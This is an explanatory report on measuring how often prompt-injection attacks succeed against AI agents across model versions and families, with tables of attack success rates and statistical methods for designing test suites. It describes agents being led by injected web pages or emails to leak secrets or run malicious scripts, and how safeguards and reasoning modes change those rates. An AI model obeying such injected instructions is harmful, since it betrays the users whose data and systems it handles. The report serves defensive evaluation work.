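Shade learned its coding attacks on earlier models, so part of the fall from 7.03% to 0.56% in the later results for Opus 5 could be because those attacks no longer suit the target. In computer use, however, Anthropic optimised the attacker directly against the test cases, and the rate fell just as sharply. This makes a general improvement more likely, at least in those 14 scenarios.

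Even if a test set is kept out of training, a developer can gradually fit models to it by using it to choose which ones to release. This would happen if the developer checked many candidate models on the same 129 environments and released the one that did best.

OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.5 don't settle the question, because even a large improvement on known attacks could reflect the model's familiarity with them. According to VentureBeat, the test also covered only the connectors that link the model to outside services.

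### Changing the setting and keeping the model

Changing a model's setting can alter the attack success rate as much as changing its version can, but many published comparisons change several things at once.

| Contrast | Success rates | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser, reasoning off and on | 17.8%, 31.5% | Reasoning mode |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser, safeguards off and on | 31.5%, 0.5% | A package of safeguards |
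| GPT-4o under two confidentiality policies | 48.8%, 0% | A catch-all clause in the policy |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off and on | 35%, 30% | Reasoning and training |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off and on | 88.3%, 43.5% | Reasoning and the course of the conversation |
| Llama 3.1 8B in two agents | 62.5%, 21.2% | Agent software, prompt format and numerical precision |
| GPT-4o through the API and the ChatGPT product | Up to 100%, 0 of 48 | Several layers, possibly including the model |

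The browser tests of Opus 4.8 best isolate the effect of reasoning, because the version, the environments and the attacks stay the same. Attacks succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 environments with reasoning on and in 60 with it off. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, McNemar's test would give p = 0.01, and more overlap between them would make p smaller. Reasoning therefore made this version easier to inject in a browser.

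In coding, reasoning had the opposite effect on Opus 4.8. Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with reasoning on and 17.44% with it off. In computer use, the two rates were close, at 7.14% and 6.21%. For Sonnet 5, reasoning made almost no difference in coding but cut the rate in computer use from 6.04% to 2.25%. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of reasoning on one version or task and use it to adjust results for others.

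The Kimi K2 result is harder to interpret. The Arena's organisers suggest that reasoning may have made the model more resistant. But Moonshot AI, the developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model with further training, so reasoning wasn't the only difference. The choice of attacks probably narrowed the gap this time. Only the reasoning version had been a target in the competition, so the set includes attacks selected for breaking it. Without them, its rate would probably be lower than 30% and the gap wider than five points.

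Grok 4.1 Fast shows a much larger gap between its reasoning and non-reasoning variants in the multi-turn test by Conley and Chang at Cisco. The test used roughly 97 conversations for each variant, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the attacker adapts to the replies, so the two variants see different text after the opening message. The result therefore shows how well an attacker does over a whole conversation, not how reasoning changes the response to a fixed payload. Much of the test also concerns jailbreaks, so the gap may be different for injected emails.

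A few words in the system prompt can matter as much as a reasoning mode. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o a confidentiality policy that banned several specific ways of leaking the secret and also said the agent must not transmit it "in any form". The reworded attack pages failed in all 120 attempts. When they removed that phrase but kept the specific bans, the pages succeeded in 39 of 80 attempts. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of one clause, and the difference is far larger than the variation between their repeated runs. They still describe the defence as brittle because it depends on the model treating every new phrasing as covered by the policy.

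### Safeguards and finished products

Developers add safeguards that check a model's inputs or the actions it attempts. Anthropic uses probes that inspect the results of tool calls for likely injections. Its auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier. In the browser test, auto mode cut successful attempts on Opus 4.8 to one in 1,290. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without auto mode and in none with it. The large differences between versions almost disappeared when auto mode was on.

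With no failures in 129 environments, the Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is 2.9%. This bound applies only to these attacks, which red teamers had developed on Opus 4.7. Unless the red teamers could also try the attacks out against auto mode, the result is little evidence of how well the safeguards would stop an attacker who can adapt to them.

A company's safeguards can be much less effective in one setting than in another. In Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the attack success rate by 98% in the browser, 70% in coding and 28% in computer use. The number of computer use scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight of 14 when safeguards were added. Anthropic attributes the increase to one success in 200 attempts at a scenario that had none without safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the safeguards did harm.

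Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment against four models that newer releases have since replaced.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
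| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, the rate was the same for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The improved safeguards cut it by more than four fifths for both models. A customer who compared the extension before and after that update could easily have attributed the improvement to the new model.

Even without safeguards, the software around a model can change the result. Rahman and Kim ran the same kinds of attack page on Llama 3.1 8B in two agents. The pages succeeded in 62.5% of attempts in the agent that used a compressed copy of the weights and asked the model to write its action as structured text. They succeeded in 21.2% in the agent that used more precise weights and the model's own chat format. Rahman and Kim attribute the gap to the agent and the software that ran the model, and they compare defences only within one of the two set-ups.

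They also tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a fake secret. The product leaked nothing in 48 valid attempts, which puts an upper bound of 7.4% on its leak rate. Two of the pages, run 20 times each, had succeeded in 100% and 70% of attempts on GPT-4o through the API, so the product was clearly more resistant to those pages.

The reason is unknown. Rahman and Kim list five possibilities: a different underlying model, a browsing tool that cleans up pages, a classifier for injections, a stricter system prompt, and the way they measured leaks. Through the API, the agent could send the secret to an outside address. They connected no such tool in ChatGPT, so a leak counted only if the secret appeared in the visible reply, where a filter can catch it more easily. On one page, ChatGPT refused and explained that it saw only a placeholder. Rahman and Kim take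 this as a sign of a classifier on the input, but a model could produce the same refusal without one.

Outsiders can't remove these layers one at a time, but OpenAI could run the same pages on the model alone, then add the system prompt, the browsing tool and each filter in turn, and record where the leaks stop.

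## What must a test suite contain before it supports a claim about a model family?

A claim about a model family covers its members, so the sample size that matters most is the number of members tested. Extra attempts on one member measure that member more precisely but don't show how much the others differ from it. The Arena competition included tens of thousands of attempts on one family, yet its results still show little about a member that wasn't tested.

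### Predicting a fourth Claude model

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* covers three models of the Claude 4.5 generation, all since superseded. Attacks succeeded in 61 of 11,969 attempts on Opus, 136 of 13,603 on Sonnet and 177 of 13,696 on Haiku. The pooled rate is 374 of 39,268, or 0.95%, with a Wilson interval of 0.86% to 1.05%. That narrow interval applies only to a mixture of these three models, weighted by how often participants attacked each one, and not to Claude 4.5 models in general.

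To predict the rate for a fourth member, suppose that the natural logarithms of the members' rates are draws from one normal distribution. The three logarithms are −5.28, −4.61 and −4.35. Their mean is −4.74, which corresponds to a rate of 0.87%, and their standard deviation s is 0.48. With m members tested, the 95% prediction range for the next one is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m).

The 1 under the square root allows for the new member's own difference from the mean, and the 1/m allows for error in the mean. The multiplier t is 4.30 because the standard deviation is estimated from only three models. It would be 1.96 if the tester knew the true standard deviation. The range is therefore −4.74 ± 2.39, which converts to rates from about 0.08% to 9.5%, a more than 100-fold difference.

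More attempts would hardly help. The sampling variance of a log rate is about one divided by the number of successes, which accounts for only about 4% of the variance between the three models. Unlimited attempts on the same three would leave a range of about 0.08% to 9.0%. Testing more members narrows it much faster, as this illustration shows for the same mean and standard deviation:

| Members tested | 95% range for the next member |
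|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08% to 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.20% to 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.28% to 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.31% to 2.4% |
| Unlimited | 0.34% to 2.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra models. The last row still isn't a single number, because members really do differ.

### What the prediction assumes

The calculation treats the three models as random draws, but Anthropic designed them as a large, a medium and a small model. If "the Claude 4.5 family" means just those three, the competition tested every member, and the right summary is three separate rates. A prediction is only useful for a model outside the three, such as a later addition, and the tester needs a reason to think that model resembles them.

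Three points are too few to check whether log rates follow a normal distribution. The log scale also fails when rates are high. In the comparison that Schneier on Security quotes, the three GPT-5.6 models had rates of 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts, and the same method gives an upper limit of 211%. Log-odds keep the limits between 0 and 100% and give a range of 2.5% to 88%. For the Claude models, whose rates are low, switching to log-odds only lowers the upper limit from 9.5% to 8.9%.

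Some of the spread may come from the reasoning setting rather than the models, since only Haiku had its reasoning mode on. Participants also reused attacks, so more than 4% of the variance could be noise.

The range also applies only to a similar mix of attacks and attackers. In its browser extension tests, Anthropic made roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per condition on the same three models. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time on Opus, 13.8% on Sonnet and 12.0% on Haiku. These rates are about ten times as high as the Arena's, and Sonnet and Haiku rank in the opposite order. The same log-rate calculation gives a range of 2.7% to 45% for a fourth member, compared with 0.08% to 9.5% in the Arena.

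Testers can narrow a prediction by learning the typical spread from other families. If the standard deviation of 0.48 were known exactly, the range predicted from the Arena would shrink to between 0.29% and 2.6%. The available estimates of the standard deviation, in log-odds, are fairly similar: about 0.5 for the Claude models in the Arena, 0.3 for the same models in Anthropic's test and 0.6 for the GPT-5.6 models. But each estimate comes from three models, and the Arena result alone is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.25 to 3.

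### The same attacks on every member

A fair comparison of family members must separate differences between the attacks from differences between the models. In a crossed design, the tester does this by running the same cases on every member and version, repeating each case a fixed number of times. Each case combines a user task, an injection task, a template and one wording of that template.

The list can contain a sample of the possible combinations. Combining five injection tasks, 20 user tasks, 20 templates and three wordings in every possible way would make 6,000 cases per model before any repeats. The tester can assign user tasks to payloads at random, as long as each model gets the same assignment. Every model should also run in the same setting, with the cases in random order and spread over several days, so that a temporary change in one provider's service isn't mistaken for a property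 of the model.

Each part of the design makes it possible to measure one source of variation. Several wordings per template show whether the template is strong or one wording succeeded by chance. Testing two versions of each member shows how much of the difference between members could be ordinary change from one release to the next. Repeating each test helps separate real effects from noise. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models' performance across languages, leaves the most detailed interaction out of its statistical model because, with one observation per combination, it can't be separated from noise. Likewise, a single successful injection can't show whether the payload suits that particular model or succeeded by chance.

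### From clustered errors to multilevel models

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to calculate error bars for evaluations whose questions come in related groups, or clusters. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, restates the formula:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ].

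SE is the usual standard error, n is the number of scores, s_ic is score i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all pairs of scores in the same cluster. If two attempts with one template tend to succeed or fail together, the product of their scores' differences from s̄ is positive on average, and the standard error grows. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, reports that it can be around three times SE on real evaluations.

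This formula handles one kind of cluster, but an injection attempt belongs to a template, a task and a model at once. A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical or mixed-effects model, gives each of these groupings its own term. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute recommend such models for AI evaluations and list differences between model families among the variation these models can capture.

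For prompt injection, let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. A suitable model is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = μ + a + b + c + d + e + g.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| μ | The log-odds of success for a typical payload on a typical member |
| a, model | How much more or less vulnerable one member is than the typical one |
| b, version | How one release of that member differs from its other releases |
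| c, task | How easy an attack is with a particular user task and injection task |
| d, template | How strong a template is across all its wordings |
| e, wording | How one wording differs from the others of the same template |
| g, model and template together | How much better or worse a template works on one member than a and d predict |

Every term except μ varies around zero with its own standard deviation, which the software estimates from the data. Repeats need no term because each is a fresh draw with the same p. If the tester runs the suite on several days, another term can represent the day.

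For example, if μ = −3, the chance of success is 4.7%. A strong template with d = 2 raises it to 27%. That template succeeds 38% of the time on a vulnerable member with a = 0.5 and 18% of the time on a resistant one with a = −0.5.

The term g is needed because a template can work well on one family and badly on another. The Arena's organisers used language models to sort attempts into 27 strategies. Forged delimiters were among the more effective strategies against the GPT and Claude models, while the open-weight models were more susceptible to strategies that didn't rank near the top overall. If g varies a lot, a member's average rate poorly predicts how it will do against any particular attack.

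Multilevel models use partial pooling, which pulls estimates based on little data towards the average of their group. A template that succeeds in two of two attempts gets an estimated rate well below 100%, unless other templates also succeed nearly every time. Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared multilevel models with three other approaches, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. On a test of agents, the multilevel estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The paper also promotes the HiBayES software. Neither work tested multilevel models on prompt injection.

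### Mistakes that the software won't catch

Mandujano Reyes treats the models as fixed effects, so his analysis estimates how those particular models differ and assumes no wider population, which is right for a leaderboard. A claim about a family requires treating its members as random effects, because the analysis can then estimate how much members vary and predict the results of a member that nobody has tested.

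He also found that leaving out a term can lose most of the precision gained by giving every model the same questions. He compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a term only for subject, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a direct question-by-question comparison. In an injection test, the equivalent mistake would be to include a term for the template but not for each payload.

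In his data, only three of the five apparently significant pairs remained significant after a correction for 15 comparisons. He also warns that the software can estimate weak variation between clusters as zero. A tester who sees a zero should check it against Miller's formula before concluding that templates don't matter.

With few models from a family, the answer also depends on what the tester assumes before seeing the data. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, a distribution of plausible values, for each standard deviation. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise, uses a prior that gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between training runs is below about 1. That is reasonable for 72 trained models. If a tester used the same prior for three Claude models, where the data allow standard deviations up to 3, much of the apparent precision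 would come from the prior. Testers should therefore report the prediction under at least two priors.

The statistical model can also include predictors such as size. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which measures knowledge across languages, gives each family its own starting level and slope for the effect of parameter count. A similar analysis of injection results could test whether larger models within a family resist better, which Fisher's comparison of models from different companies couldn't determine.

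### A budget in four stages

A tester doesn't need to start with a family study. Each stage in this illustration supports a broader claim than the one before, and the tester can stop when there is enough evidence for the decision.

| Stage | Models | Injection tasks | Templates | Wordings of each | Repeats | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| One version | 1 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 600 |
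| Comparison | 2 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 1,200 |
| Family | 8 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 4,800 |

The number of attempts is the product of the other columns. User tasks rotate through the payloads in the same order for every model, so they add no attempts. The totals for the comparison and family stages include the previous stage's attempts if the versions and settings haven't changed.

To estimate the resulting precision, suppose a typical payload succeeds 10% of the time on a typical member of the family. Suppose also that success rates, measured in log-odds, have standard deviations of 1.0 between templates, 1.0 between wordings of one template, 0.5 between members and 0.5 for the interaction between member and template. Extending the variance formula for payloads and repeats to include these terms gives approximate 95% ranges.

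The pilot can show that a version is vulnerable and reveal mistakes in the scorer. It also gives a first estimate of how much results vary across templates and wordings, which the tester needs to plan the later stages. Its range for a typical payload's success rate is 3% to 28%, which is too wide to be useful. If the tester uses the pilot to pick strong payloads, the later stages need new ones, because the chosen payloads would inflate the rate.

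With 600 attempts on one version, the range narrows to 6–16%. This supports a claim about that version in that setting, for attacks from the same sources as the 20 templates. Each injection task gets 120 attempts, enough to see large differences between tasks.

The comparison runs the same 600 attempts on a second model. Because both models receive identical payloads, the strength of the templates mostly cancels out. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, the test would detect the difference about three times in four. A detected difference would support the claim that one version resists these kinds of attack better than the other, but not a claim about their families.

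Results from eight members support a claim about a family. The tester can report each member's success rate and predict that a typical payload would succeed between 3% and 32% of the time on a ninth member. That range is wide, but spending the same 4,800 attempts on only three members would widen it to between 0.8% and 61%. The study above uses one version of each member. Testing a second version of each would double the number of attempts and show how long the claim is likely to hold.

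Few families have eight members. For a family of three, the last stage is to test all three and report a rate for each. The tester could add earlier versions of the same line to predict the next release, but successive versions aren't random draws, because vendors change their training on purpose. The rate can also rise from one version to the next, as it did with Claude Opus 4.8.

All these figures are for a typical payload. In this illustration, a typical payload succeeds 10% of the time, but the average attack success rate over all payloads is about 16% because a few very strong payloads pull it up. To get the average, the tester should average the predicted rates of individual payloads rather than convert μ into a percentage.

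### Held-out payloads, adaptive attacks and renewal

The 20 templates need to include some that neither the developer nor the public has seen. Holding back a few wordings of a public template isn't enough, because a model's training on the other wordings may carry over to them. In the budget above, five of the 20 templates could come from writers who haven't seen the other 15. The tester should also run these five on an older version, to check that they aren't just stronger attacks than the other 15.

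The suite also needs an adaptive part, because a static list can't show how well a model resists an attacker who learns from failures. In the Arena, successes on each model grew roughly in line with attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. The number of cases an attacker breaks therefore depends on how many tries the test allows, so the tester has to fix that number in advance. For example, giving the same automated attacker up to 50 tries at each of 20 cases on each of eight members would add as many as 8,000 attempts, more than the whole crossed study.

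The adaptive part needs a separate analysis, because its payloads differ from model to model. Its result is the share of cases broken within 1, 10 and 50 tries. If 10 of 20 cases are broken, the interval is 30% to 70%, so this part reveals only large differences between models in the family.

Results for each injection task should appear next to the average. CAISI notes that tasks differ in their consequences as well as their success rates. In its test, attacks that got the agent to run a malicious script succeeded often and were highly damaging, since such a script lets the attacker do many other things. If a family's average improves because its models stop sending harmless emails, but they still run malicious scripts, users are hardly safer.

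A suite also goes out of date. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's recent comparisons replaced the older ART benchmark because Claude models resisted nearly all of ART's attacks. Model families also gain new members. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which tracks reasoning tests, has entries for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November. A study of Gemini 4 that began with Argon would have been missing two members within a month.

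Testers can replace a quarter of the templates each time they renew the suite and keep the rest for comparison with earlier results. They should also run the new templates on at least one old model version.

### What current suites provide

Existing suites contain most of the necessary parts, but not together.

| Test | Members of one family | Attacks | Private or adaptive part |
|---|---|---|---|
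| AgentDojo's 2024 comparison | Two of the three Claude 3 models | One template in 629 cases, one run each | None in the main comparison |
| CAISI's test | One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | New attacks, with 25 runs for five injection tasks | Held-out user tasks and attacks made for the model |
| Arena transfer test | Three Claude 4.5 models, two each from GPT-5 and Nova | 2,679 successful attacks, one run each | Most attack texts private |
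| Anthropic's coding tests with Shade | Several generations of Claude | An adaptive attacker with 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios | Adaptive, with a fixed number of tries |

A test suite needs more than a large number of cases to support a claim about a model family. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, more than the original AgentDojo, but we can't tell from that count alone how many independent templates the cases cover or how stable each result is.

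The Arena transfer test comes closest to a crossed design, since nearly all its attacks ran on every model. However, the attacks were chosen because they had already worked, and the organisers acknowledge that running each one only once may give unreliable results. They recommend several runs in future and plan to renew the benchmark every quarter. They published the scenarios and scoring code but kept most of the attack texts private. The public texts include 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model, which makes these attacks safe to share but of little use for testing closed models.

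None of the four tests appears to vary the wording of each template systematically. A multilevel model of their results could therefore separate the effects of family members and tasks, but not the effect of a template from the effect of its wording. Adding two rewordings of each attack to the Arena's transfer test would fix this for that test, but would triple the number of runs.

### What to publish

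A summary rate isn't enough for anyone else to fit a multilevel model. The most useful thing a tester can publish is a table with one row per attempt, containing:

- the member, the exact version and the setting;
- the user task and the injection task;
- code numbers for the template, the wording and the writer;
- the number of the repeat and the date;
- for adaptive attacks, the number of tries so far;
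- the scorer's verdict and, for the attempts checked by hand, the human verdict.

Outsiders can group the attempts by code number without seeing the payloads, so the table doesn't expose a private test set. Tools for such tables already exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software reads logs from Inspect, an evaluation program that works with CAISI's version of AgentDojo.

With the table, the tester should state which models make up the family and how they chose the ones they tested. The report should also give the estimated standard deviation for each term, the predicted range for an untested member and the rates by injection task. A reader can then see whether a wide range comes from the models or the templates, and which of the two a further study should add.

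Vendors publish much less. For models of early 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported rates by type of application, for repeated attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI and Google published none of these in full for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

### Can a larger suite repeat the same bias?

A large test suite can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues say they worry mainly about systematic errors, not sampling variation. In their example, harmful behaviour is defined as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A large test could measure the rate of such replies very precisely, but the result would be useless as a measure of safety.

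If one person writes all 20 templates, the extra attempts in the third and fourth stages of the budget only repeat that person's habits on more models. Suppose the average strength of payloads varies between writers with a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds. Using one writer then adds a variance of 0.49, almost six times the total from all other sources in the 600-attempt stage. Using seven writers would reduce it to 0.07 with no extra attempts. A larger suite is therefore worthwhile if it adds writers, templates and family members, but adding repeats is mostly wasteful.

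Drawing payloads from varied writers can't remove a bias they all share. If nobody has thought of a type of attack, no statistical model will include it in the range. A scorer that misses hidden payments will miss them in every row of the table. The tester should therefore check the scorer and the choice of injection tasks in the pilot, when mistakes are easy to fix, and name the sources of the payloads in any claim about the family.

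### Why measure models if any of them can be hijacked?

Many security specialists would skip the family study and assume that every model will sometimes follow injected instructions. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) take this position in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They put a small program between the agent and its tools that checks each proposed action against what the user's task allows, applying the same rules however the attacker manipulated the model. In a test with two small open models, the program blocked most of the attacker's actions, but the attacks were static and much of the other evidence comes from simulation. The Arena's organisers also call for system-level protection, because attacks on the most resistant model transferred so widely to other models.

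The argument is convincing for actions with severe consequences. An assistant that can empty a bank account needs a limit outside the model whether its attack success rate is 0.5% or 5%, and no family study would change that. Dziemian supports the same conclusion, noting that agents may read thousands of outside texts a day, which makes a rate of 0.5% a serious risk. This overstates the danger a little, because the rate applies only to attacks, and most emails aren't attacks. Still, at 0.5% an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average for one success, which takes little effort against an email assistant.

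External controls leave some risk, though, and its size depends on the model. A program that lets the model send emails can't easily detect a false statement or a link to a fake login page in them. Suppose attackers send 1,000 malicious emails a year and the controls stop 95% of the harmful actions the model attempts. If the controls work equally well on both models, one harmful action a year gets through with a model that follows 2% of the injections, compared with ten for a model that follows 20%.

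The rate at which prompt injections succeed against each model matters when a company chooses between models for the same system or decides whether to install a new version. It also helps the company decide how many actions need human approval, since a more vulnerable model will send more bad requests to the reviewers. Developers need it to find out whether a change in training has worked. For all these decisions, a test of the exact versions in the company's own setting is better evidence than a family average.

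A company needs a family-level rate when it doesn't know in advance which version it will use. It might approve every model in a family for handling customer email, or sign a contract that lets the provider switch to a newer release without notice. It would then be relying on models it hasn't tested, which may not exist yet. If the range for an untested model includes rates the company couldn't accept, it can limit its approval to named versions and rerun the suite before each change.
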